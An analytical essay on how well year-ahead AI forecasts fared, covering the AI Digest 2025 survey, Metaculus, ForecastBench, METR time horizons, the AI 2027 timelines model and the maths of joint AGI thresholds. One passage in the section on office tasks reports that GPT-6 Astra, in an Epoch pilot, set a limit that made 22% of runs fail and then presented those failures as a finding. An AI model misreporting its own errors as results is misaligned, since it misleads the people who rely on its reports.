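Forecasts made about a year ahead have mostly missed by months, some too early and some too late. The fullest record is a public survey about AI progress in 2025. AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI, ran it with the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that 421 people took part in the survey between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had heard of it through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would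 lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI thinks the respondents expected faster near-term progress than almost anyone else.

The respondents forecast what the best score on each of five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. Figures in brackets include o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI announced while the survey was open. The last column covers respondents who also gave an 80% interval.

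| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% | 76.5% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right. Respondents with high forecasts for OSWorld saw its tasks as engineering problems that more effort would solve, while those with low forecasts thought models would struggle to interpret the screen. Epoch AI points out that a model can do much of the test without using the graphical interface. OSWorld's owners also changed most of the tasks in July 2025, so the result comes from a partly different test.

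People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than the other forecasters. They were slightly less accurate, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.39). One year of benchmark results therefore did little to show which group had the better long-range forecast.

### Why Cybench and SWE-bench Verified went wrong

Cybench consists of 40 tasks from hacking competitions, which took the fastest human teams between 2 minutes and 25 hours. Epoch AI read a few dozen written explanations and identified two likely reasons for the 20-point miss. Some respondents argued that the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from past scores. Others expected companies to withhold high scores, since these might invite scrutiny by suggesting that a model could carry out cyberattacks.

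The starting score was also out of date. The organisers told respondents that the record was 35%, but the US AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with OpenAI's o1. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that gain to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

Respondents' median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, but the score stayed near 80%. They had argued that its coding tasks suited reasoning models, that companies trained specifically for the test, and that scores usually rise quickly in the middle of an S-curve. Epoch AI considers all three arguments sound and finds the result slightly puzzling. By 7 April 2026 the record was 93.9%, so a model passed 88% at most 14 weeks after the survey's target date.

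The starting score for this test is disputed. Binksmith and colleagues did not count o3's 71.7%, because they accepted only single attempts and understood that score to be the best of five. By their count, the record at the end of 2024 was 62%, so the score rose 19 points during 2025 instead of 9. At that faster pace, an error of a given size in the score moves the date about half as far as it would at 0.77 points a month.

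*AI 2027* overestimated progress on the same benchmark. A commenter on tdo's post noted that the scenario required a score of 85% by the end of August 2025, when the best score was about 75%. The record had been about 64% when the scenario came out in April, so it rose about 11 points in five months instead of the required 21. No model reached 85% until 2026, at least four months late. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that events across the whole scenario were happening at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project later raised this estimate to between 70% and 90%.

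Pimpale and colleagues' curve fits had nearly the same errors as the survey on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, but were much further than the survey from the result on RE-Bench.

### How o3 overtook the FrontierMath forecasts

FrontierMath had been public for less than two months when OpenAI announced that o3 had scored about 24%, already above the median that earlier respondents had forecast for the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI, the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 points below the eventual result and the median from after it was about 10 points above, which puts the two medians at roughly 11% and 51%. The overall median of 40% was accurate because the two groups erred in opposite directions.

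Some of the later group's error came from a change of tester. OpenAI measured the 24%, while Epoch AI, whose own best score for o3 was 18.7%, measured the 40.7% result. Someone who correctly predicted the 22-point gain between Epoch AI's two scores but added it to OpenAI's 24% would have forecast 46%, about 5 points too high.

Epoch AI's reviewer had also expected a score above 50%, and thought 75% was reasonable because about three-quarters of the problems were labeled undergraduate or graduate level. These labels turned out not to predict well which problems models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. That version of the test also has so many faulty problems that a score of 75% looks unattainable.

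### OpenAI's risk levels

The organisers also asked about OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, under which the company rated the risks from its models as low, medium, high or critical. Respondents gave the probability that the rating would rise by the end of 2025 in each of four areas, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats.

| Area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome |
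|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| CBRN | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |

OpenAI replaced the framework in April 2025. Two questions had already resolved, because the company had rated its Deep Research system medium on cybersecurity and o3-mini medium on autonomy. The new framework had no persuasion category, so the question about persuasion could not be resolved.

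Respondents underestimated the CBRN rating mainly because they doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help. Many argued that a model would struggle to invent a new kind of threat, and Epoch AI agrees. But the rating could also rise if a model helped people with basic training to create a known threat, and Epoch AI thinks GPT-5.2 met that condition.

In May 2025, Binksmith and colleagues had expected to void the CBRN question too, because the new framework tracked only biological and chemical threats. Resolving it instead makes the respondents look much less accurate. The median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26 across the three resolved questions, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Without the CBRN question, the score would be 0.14.

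### Did shorter horizons or larger crowds help on Metaculus?

The Metaculus AI Progress Tournament provides more questions to check. In an analysis for Open Philanthropy, Prieto looked for bias and also measured the accuracy of the 69 resolved forecasts with a log score. The score is higher when a forecaster put more probability density on the value that occurred, and it is zero when the forecaster spread the probability evenly over the permitted range.

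The Metaculus crowd had an average score of 0.70, compared with 2.17 on all numerical questions the site had resolved and 1.77 on an earlier series of AI questions there. About 70% of the crowd's forecasts scored above zero. The tournament offered prize money, which should have encouraged careful forecasts, so the questions may have been harder than usual.

Accuracy did not change with the time between a question's closing date and its resolution. Prieto was mostly comparing horizons of less than a year with horizons of about two years, so we can infer little from this about forecasts five years ahead. Accuracy also did not improve with the number of forecasters. Each question had between 25 and 100 forecasters, and Prieto suspects that adding more beyond that helps very little.

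The largest errors were not near misses. None of them seemed to come from a result published just before the deadline, as Minerva's did.

### When will AI match superforecasters?

Some forecasts of this length are now reaching their target dates. On ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks language models for the probabilities of future events and compares their accuracy with superforecasters'. In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported in *How well can large language models predict the future?* that, after adjusting for question difficulty, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, had 0.101 (lower is better). The best models' scores had been improving by about 0.016 a year, and a linear extrapolation had them matching superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

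If the projection started from GPT-4.5's own score, the gap of 0.020 would close in 15 months, by May 2026. The projected date is six months later because GPT-4.5 was ahead of the fitted line when it came out in February 2025.

Half of the overall score comes from questions that a program generates from data such as economic statistics, and half from questions on prediction platforms. The trend for data questions reached parity in June 2026 and the trend for platform questions in March 2026. Both dates are earlier than the overall date, which is possible because different models led on each type, o3 on data questions and GPT-4.5 on platform questions. The platform trend is also less meaningful than it looks, since several models copied market forecasts given in their prompts. GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts.

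Superforecasters still led the overall leaderboard in early 2026, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). On platform questions, the nearest AI entrant's error score was almost 50% higher than theirs. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, also objects to treating parity on this test as parity in forecasting:

- The superforecasters answered their questions once, in 2024, and the models have since answered different ones. The comparison therefore depends on the adjustment for difficulty.
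- Many questions concern sports, weather or finance, where easy access to data helps an AI system more than good judgement does.
- Testers evaluate many systems, so one may beat the human score by luck.

The first objection is the most serious, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge the problem. GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so their scores could be compared only through other models. The leaderboard could still show a threshold crossing despite all of these objections, and the problem raised in the last one makes an early crossing more likely.

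In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected parity on ForecastBench by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033. All three dates are later than the straight-line projection.

Evidence from another platform, Metaculus, supports the earlier date. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* extended Metaculus' trend to July 2026, allowed for specialized forecasting software, and put the best AI systems at about 31 points, compared with 36 for top professional forecasters. If the AI systems gained 0.9 points a month, they would catch up around January 2027. In a recent Metaculus tournament, humans took the top two places and an AI system came third. Metaculus and ForecastBench are different tests, but these results suggest that the ForecastBench projection may be only slightly early. ForecastBench ranks a model only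 after it has 50 days of the model's forecasts, so a model that starts in late November 2026 will not appear until January.

### Time horizons at the end of 2026

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra forecast on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was 15 hours and her 80th about 40. The record on METR's tasks was then 4 hours 49 minutes. She set her forecast a little above the long-run trend because recent growth might have been faster.

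Claude Opus 4.6 came out the next month, with a horizon of about 12 hours. METR's tasks included 19 that would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. In early March, Cotra wrote in another post on Planned Obsolescence that the forecast was much too conservative. She now expected a horizon of over 100 hours at the end of the year, if METR could still measure tasks that long.

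METR's staff had made similar forecasts in late 2025, when the record was 2 hours 42 minutes. In an informal poll, 12 of them gave an average probability of 68% that the horizon would pass 16 hours by the end of 2026, and 10 gave an average of 29% that it would pass 32 hours. Interpolating between these probabilities gives a median of about 22 hours. Both probabilities were conditional on METR still reporting a comparable measure, which the staff thought only about 60% likely.

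The table compares these forecasts with the working week, or 40 hours, that Faisal reports from METR's November update.

| Forecast | Central value | Compared with 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff, late 2025 | About 22 hours | 0.9 doublings too low |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours | 0.7 doublings too low |
| Cotra, March 2026 | Over 100 hours | At least 1.3 doublings too high |

On these figures, Cotra overcorrected when she retracted her original forecast, which was closer, but it is too early to be sure. GPT-6 Astra, one of the models at 40 hours, came out on 3 September, and at the current pace the trend would rise from there to about 85 hours by the end of December. A newer model could bring the record close to her revised forecast. The 40-hour figure is also uncertain. It could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours, given the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler found for errors in human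 times.

A larger panel was too cautious even when forecasting only eight months ahead. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey, open from 20 April to 11 May, that asked what the longest 80% time horizon would be by the end of 2026. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, but on 8 May, before it closed, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Claude Mythos, which already exceeded the public's median.

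The median expert also expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If 80% horizons are still 2.45 doublings shorter than 50% horizons, as they were for GPT-5, a 50% horizon of 40 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of about seven hours. At the current pace, the 80% horizon would then reach eight hours in less than a month.

Cotra's January forecast of 169 for the Epoch Capabilities Index was also too low, as Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November. Her forecasts about particular tasks had more varied results. She reviewed ten of them in a third post on Planned Obsolescence in August 2026 and judged that AI was reaching the milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected. She had given AI about an 80% chance of solving the hardest problem at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems got perfect scores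 there in July. She had also given AI about an 80% chance of organizing a child's birthday party, but there was no clear example by August.

### How the errors differ from multi-year ones

Errors in year-ahead forecasts look small when measured in time. If scores on the 2025 benchmarks rose evenly through the year, Cybench scores reached the median forecast about five months early and OSWorld scores about three months early. SWE-bench Verified scores reached it at most 14 weeks late. By comparison, the Hypermind forecasters of 2021 expected scores on MATH to reach 50% three years later than they did.

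The short horizon only partly explains these results, since Hypermind's forecast for MATH was already 38 points too low after ten months. Forecasts for AI Digest's FrontierMath question made before OpenAI announced o3 were about 30 points too low after a year, also because of new methods. The survey's overall median was more accurate largely because later respondents could take the announcement into account.

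The errors also went in both directions, sometimes for the same person. Cotra overestimated nearly every benchmark in the 2025 survey except FrontierMath, yet finished third among all respondents. A year later, her forecasts for the time horizon and the ECI were too low. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of its forecasters did worst, relative to other respondents, on 2025 benchmarks where they had expected too much progress. Nearly all the large benchmark errors in the multi-year forecasts were underestimates. The time-horizon forecasts for 2026 were also mostly too low, but they all concern one measure in one unusually fast year.

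### Were the intervals wide enough?

Across the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey, 81% of the 684 valid intervals contained the result, close to the 80% respondents were aiming for. The true share may be slightly lower, because Epoch AI later revised the OSWorld result upwards and may not have recalculated the share for that test. Fewer than 40% of respondents who forecast a benchmark gave a valid interval, and those who did may have thought harder about uncertainty than the rest.

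Respondents' 80% intervals did worse on a question about revenue. Respondents predicted the combined annualized revenue (a month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, but the result was $30.4 billion, and only 58% of the intervals contained that figure.

The Metaculus crowd also seems to have been too confident, at least in ruling out low results. In a calibrated set of forecasts, 10% of results fall below the 10th percentile and 40% fall between the 10th and the 50th. But when the crowd expected too much progress, the result was more often below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If half of all results were below the median, at least a quarter were below the 10th percentile, which is at least 15 percentage points more than in a calibrated set. Prieto's overall test found no significant miscalibration,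 but with 69 questions it would need a discrepancy of about 16 points to detect any, so it could have missed this one.

The clearest sign of overconfidence comes from a survey by the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini. In *You should forecast the future of AI*, Carlini (2024) asked readers 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, many of which required a 90% interval. For one question, readers had to predict the share of participants that the best AI system would beat in a major programming contest. Carlini (2025) found that at most half of the intervals for this question can contain the answer, whatever it turns out to be, even though anyone could have been certain of being right by answering 0% to 100%. Some respondents put their upper limit below 50%, although Carlini thinks OpenAI's o1 could probably have beaten half the field in some contests already.

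AI Digest's respondents may have given better intervals because the organisers told them the current records and, for most tests, human scores. They also forecast only one year ahead, while Carlini's respondents forecast two to five. Carlini's questions about 2027 will help show how much the longer horizon matters. AI Digest's next survey, which closed on 25 January 2026, covers the rest of that year and will provide another set of one-year intervals to compare.

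## Why does requiring several thresholds at once push the date back?

The crossing date of a joint threshold is the date when the last of its criteria is met, so adding a criterion can delay it but never bring it forward. The length of the delay depends on how uncertain the criteria's separate dates are, how strongly those dates are correlated, and whether one criterion is expected to be met much later than the rest.

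### The latest of several dates

Let T1 to Tn be the dates on which AI systems first meet each of n criteria. The joint date T is the latest of them, so T falls by date t only if all the separate dates do. If the dates are independent,

P(T ≤ t) = F1(t) × F2(t) × … × Fn(t)

where Fi(t) is the chance that a system meets criterion i by t. If each of five criteria has an 80% chance by the end of 2028, the chance for all five is only 33%. If the same 80% of possible futures satisfied every criterion, the joint chance would be 80%. A forecaster who knows nothing about how the dates are related can say only that it lies between 0% and 80%.

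Suppose the date for meeting each criterion is normally distributed, with a median at the end of 2028 and a standard deviation of one year. If there are n independent criteria, the median date for meeting all of them is the date by which each one has a 0.5^(1/n) probability of having been met.

- Five criteria: 0.5^(1/5) = 0.871, which is 1.13 standard deviations above the median. The joint median is mid-February 2030.
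- Ten criteria: 0.5^(1/10) = 0.933, which is 1.50 standard deviations above it. The joint median is the end of June 2030.

The joint date is more than a year later, even though the forecast for each criterion has not changed. Systems have a 3% chance of meeting all five criteria by the end of 2028 and a 0.1% chance of meeting all ten.

In practice, AI abilities tend to rise together. We can represent this by splitting each date into a part that all the criteria share, C, and a part of its own, Ei:

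Ti = m + s · (√ρ · C + √(1 − ρ) · Ei)

Here m is the common median, s the standard deviation and ρ the correlation between any two dates. C and the Ei are independent standard normal variables. The shared part moves every date equally, so only the separate parts cause a delay, which is approximately

delay = s · √(1 − ρ) · en

where en is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws (1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten). The table gives the delay in years when s is one year.

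| Criteria | Independent | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| 400 | 2.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Even a correlation of 0.8 among ten criteria removes only about half of the delay. The delay grows in proportion to s, so if each date is uncertain by three years instead of one, ten independent criteria push the median back by four and a half years. Going from ten criteria to 400 only about doubles the delay.

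Joining two criteria with "or" has the opposite effect, because the target is met on the earlier of the two dates. If the dates are independent and s is one year, the median is six and a half months before the common median for "or" and six and a half months after it for "and". A forecaster should therefore check which word joins the parts of a target such as Anthropic's two-part threshold.

### One slow criterion

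Criteria rarely have equal medians. Suppose nine of the ten have a median at the end of 2027 and the tenth has a median at the end of 2030, again with a standard deviation of one year. The joint median is then less than a week after the tenth criterion's median, so a forecaster could ignore the other nine. If the tenth criterion's median were only one year later than the others, the joint median would be about eight months after it, so the other nine would still matter.

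The criterion that takes longest to meet often has the least informative trend. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of real freelance projects on which human evaluators judge an AI agent's work to be at least as good as a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out and that Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%.

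Suppose a joint target requires 90% on both this index and several exams. The index dates from October 2025, and Fable 5 came out a little over seven months later. A logistic curve through the two scores, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 90% in August 2027, and a straight line reaches it in late 2029. Better agent software produced some of the gain, so both dates may be too early. Precise forecasts for the exams would hardly help, because the joint date is at least as uncertain as the date for the index.

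### One system or several?

The calculations so far let different systems meet different criteria. Many targets require a single system to meet all the criteria, which can only make the date later.

If five companies each release a model, and each model has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of five criteria, there is an 85% chance that the models collectively meet every criterion, but only a 15% chance that at least one model meets all five on its own.

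Real models have different strengths. When GPT-6 Astra led the ECI, Lee also gave separate index values for mathematics and software engineering. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. Neither model had reached both 170 in mathematics and 167 in software engineering. If OpenAI's models gained 14 points a year in software engineering, the pace of the overall index, they would need about 11 weeks to close the three-point gap.

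### When requirements come in sequence

Sometimes work on one requirement cannot begin until a system has met another. The total time is then the sum of the durations, which is usually much longer than the longest one.

Suppose five pieces of work take one year each on average, with a standard deviation of 0.3 years. If they start together and are independent, the median time to finish all five is 1.3 years. If each can start only after the previous one finishes, the median is five years. Positive correlation between the durations shortens the time to finish parallel work, but for sequential work it leaves the average total unchanged and widens the spread. In this example, a correlation of 0.8 doubles the standard deviation of the sequential total, from 0.7 to 1.4 years.

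The "benchmarks and gaps" method behind the scenario *AI 2027* adds up durations in this way. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) used it to estimate when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder". To meet that threshold, the company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 copies of the system for each of its research engineers, with each copy doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

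Lifland and Jurkovic first forecast when AI systems would score 1.5 on five of the seven tasks in RE-Bench, a test of machine-learning research. They took this to be about the level of the best human given eight hours per task, and their logistic curve reached it in 2026. They then listed what such a system would still lack and estimated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, it would take to close each gap. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch made their own estimates. The table gives the median estimates in months.

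| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks with 80% reliability | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Working without tests or detailed instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
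| Sum of the medians | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland and Jurkovic defined each milestone as the previous one plus something harder, so systems can only reach them in order. Their simulation draws positively correlated sizes for the gaps between milestones and adds them up. It then shortens the total because AI would speed up AI research, and lengthens it because growth in computing power would slow from 2029. Finally, it subtracts the lead that companies' internal models have over their public ones, usually between a week and six months.

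When several gaps with lognormal distributions are added, the median of the total usually exceeds the sum of the medians, unless the gaps are perfectly correlated. This is because each distribution has a long tail on the late side. For working without tests or detailed instructions, Lifland's median is 6 months and the 80% interval runs from 0.8 to 45 months, but the long tail raises the average to about 21 months. The long tail also puts the median later than the most likely year. In the first version of Lifland's model, a superhuman coder was most likely to arrive in 2027, but the median was December 2028 and the 80% interval extended beyond 2050.

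The weakest point is the treatment of overlap. Companies work on all the gaps at once, so adding the gaps together is correct only if each one includes just the time left after systems have crossed the earlier ones. Lifland and Jurkovic reduced their estimates to allow for this overlap. For work without clear feedback, Lifland began with the 1 to 18 months of progress that agents would lose if they could no longer make several attempts and keep the best. He multiplied this by 2 to 10 to cover tasks that are very hard to evaluate. He then took 10% to 50% of the result, because a system capable of huge coding projects would already have crossed most of the gap. FutureSearch's median for the same gap was three times as long as Lifland's. There is little data on how large the reduction should be.

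A forum user called titotal published a detailed critique of the model, objecting among other things that the maximum RE-Bench score was a guess and that the RE-Bench forecast did not fit the trend in time horizons. The forecasters largely agreed. They defended the guess as better than fitting no curve, but accepted that RE-Bench might not belong in the model. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demanded too close a match with past data.

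Lifland and Jurkovic also reported an error in their own code. If AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the factor halfway through should have been 1.87, but the program used 3.06. The error made the median about nine months too early. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, mainly to allow for diminishing returns to research, and his median moved to March 2030. The best RE-Bench score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, so AI systems had not completed the first step by then.

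The group has since built a different model. According to *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the model's original version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) an automated coder would need. This avoids counting overlapping gaps twice but depends more heavily on one measure. The old method let anyone who disagreed about a particular gap change that row and see the effect on the date.

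### How strongly do AI abilities move together?

For criteria that companies can work on in parallel, the delay depends on how correlated they are. Krakauer treated AI models like people taking a set of intelligence tests, and measured how much of the variation in their scores a single general factor could explain. That factor explained 90% of the variation between 19 models across MMLU, GSM8K, MATH, HumanEval and GPQA Diamond. The usual figure for human intelligence tests is 40% to 60%.

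This share is not itself a correlation. If K tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the general factor explains

share = (1 + (K − 1) · r)/K

Five unrelated tests would still give a share of 20%. A share of 90% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.88.

Much of the 90% comes from the passage of time. Later models are better at nearly everything, so their scores on different tests correlate, but a forecaster has already allowed for the upward trend in each test. A joint date depends on whether models that are ahead of the trend on one test are also ahead on the others. When Krakauer removed the trend, the average correlation was 0.71 and the general factor's share was 77%.

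The factor also seems to have weakened. The next table excludes GPQA Diamond and uses the other four tests. The last column applies each average correlation to the earlier example of ten criteria with a standard deviation of one year.

| Models released | Number | Average correlation | General factor's share | Delay from ten criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 0.5 years |
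| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 0.8 years |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 1.2 years |

On all five tests, the share fell from 92% in the first period to 77% in the second. Krakauer attributes the decline to specialization. In the first period companies mostly trained larger models on more data, which improved everything at once. Later they also trained specifically for code, reasoning and tool use. The last row is weak evidence, because four models are too few for a significance test. By then the best models were also close to the ceiling on several of the tests, where differences between scores are largely noise.

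Krakauer also reports that models trade one ability against another, because most correlations between the tests turn negative once the general factor is removed. The correlations then average −0.24. But subtracting a factor that weights five tests almost equally forces the remaining scores to add up to nearly zero, which by itself produces an average of about −0.25, so the negative average is not evidence of a trade-off.

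A computer can check the answers to all five of these tests, but joint targets often include work that is harder to grade. Epoch AI gave models some of its own office tasks, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results by hand as it would an employee's. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of the ECI, but Astra averaged 65% on the office tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

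In the previous round, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, found that the two companies' earlier models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both scored 65%. If Epoch AI graded both rounds alike, Anthropic's newer model scored 17 points higher on office work than its predecessor, while OpenAI's scored the same as its predecessor, although both moved up the index. Two models are too few to give a reliable correlation, but they show that systems with nearly the same index value can differ on practical work by as much as a model gains in one release. This fits METR's finding that models do worse on tasks that need judgement.

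Each office task is itself a joint threshold. A score of 65% means that the work met 65% of the items on a grading list, and Epoch AI would hand a task over to a model only at 100%. If a list has 20 items and a model passes each independently, it would need to pass each item 96.6% of the time to have an even chance of passing them all. One mistake can spoil an otherwise good report. For example, Hong and colleagues describe a pilot experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models.

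A correlation of about 0.7 seems a reasonable starting point for a target made up of exams. A lower value is safer if the target also includes office work or robotics, though no study has measured the correlation for such a mix.

### Metaculus's two questions about general AI

The best-known joint targets in AI forecasting are two Metaculus questions. One of them, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, requires a single system to meet all four of its criteria.

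| Criterion | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Pass a text-based Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | The Loebner competition no longer runs |
| Score 90% on WinoGrande or a similar test of common sense | Probably within reach since 2025 |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | Score reached, but the data limit is hard to verify |
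| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | No accepted demonstration by a system that also meets the rest |

For the second row, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* gives an equation that implies a WinoGrande score of 93% for GPT-5, using a capability of 2.65 for the model and a difficulty of 0 and slope of 1 for the benchmark. For the third row, OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section, where the question requires about 600. But companies train models on much of the public web, which contains many old exams. The obstacles to resolution therefore seem to be the data limit, the video game and the need to demonstrate everything with one system, more than any exam score.

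*When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020) sets four harder criteria, all of which a single system must meet. It must pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio, in which the judges try to expose it. It must assemble a complicated model car from instructions written for people. It must average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming test. The best models now average more than 90% on MMLU, but companies seldom publish results for every subject and rarely report APPS. The model car seems likely to take the longest. Fable 5.2 succeeded with a two-arm robot in simulation, but the question requires a physical robot.

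The forecasts have moved a long way in both directions. The table gives the median at various times.

| Time of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | December 2026 | |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| October 2025 | August 2027 | October 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| July 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The median for weakly general AI was 24 months away in December 2024, 22 months away in October 2025 and 24 months away in June 2026, although models made large gains on nearly every benchmark over that period. We would expect this if resolution depended mainly on somebody running the remaining tests. If there is always a 30% chance that somebody runs them within the next year, the median stays about two years away until somebody does.

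By July, Metaculus forecasters had moved the date nine months earlier. The median for general AI moved three and a half years later during 2025, then almost three years earlier. Progress on the exams went in one direction throughout, so it doesn't easily explain swings this large. They could reflect changing views about robotics, or about how strictly Metaculus will apply the criteria.

### An average or a minimum?

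Barnett's MMLU criterion combines an average with a minimum, and the two can behave very differently. *A Definition of AGI*, published by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in October 2025, has the same problem on a larger scale. As Krakauer notes, it defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it bases its measure on a theory of human intelligence. The definition divides ability into ten domains that count for 10% each:

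- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
- long-term memory storage
- long-term memory retrieval
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 an overall score of 27% and GPT-5 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, but both models got zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning from experience.

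A straight line through the two totals, 29 months apart, reaches 100% in early 2029. That date looks reasonable only because an average doesn't show the slowest domain. The lowest domain score was zero for both models, so there is no trend in it to extend. A system could average 90% while scoring zero in one domain, which would meet a threshold of "90% overall" but not one of "90% in every domain".

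Current models show the same unevenness. The research firm SemiAnalysis tests models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. A target based on the overall score would let Astra's strengths offset that weakness, but a target with a minimum in every field would not.

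Using a system's lowest domain score is the better choice if one weak ability can stop the system from doing the whole job, but it is more sensitive to noise. If a system's true score is exactly at the threshold in each of ten domains and the errors are independent, it has about a 0.1% chance of passing all ten in one sitting.

### Every occupation at once

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its 2026 panel about an even broader target, AI that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens by 2100, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

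Superforecasters gave the milestone an 80% chance of happening this century. Their overall median is therefore later than 2047. It is the year by which 62.5% of the futures with a crossing have had one, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. (This is approximate, because the middle forecaster on one question need not be the middle forecaster on the other.)

The same superforecasters expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, so the two medians are 19 years apart. The number of occupations alone cannot explain this gap. Even if 400 criteria were independent and had equal medians, the median date for meeting all of them would be only 2.9 standard deviations later. To produce a 19-year gap, each occupation's date would need a standard deviation of more than six years, or about 14 years if the dates had a correlation of 0.8. The panel probably also expects AI to meet the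 criteria for some occupations much later than for others, perhaps because those occupations depend on personal trust, unrecorded knowledge or judgement that is hard to train.

The word "every" in such a definition can push the date back considerably. Ethan Mollick, who writes about the practical use of AI, defines AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) concludes that Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, held back by important areas where it still falls well behind people. An expert could agree with him and still forecast 2050 for every occupation, because "most" allows a system to fail in its weakest areas.

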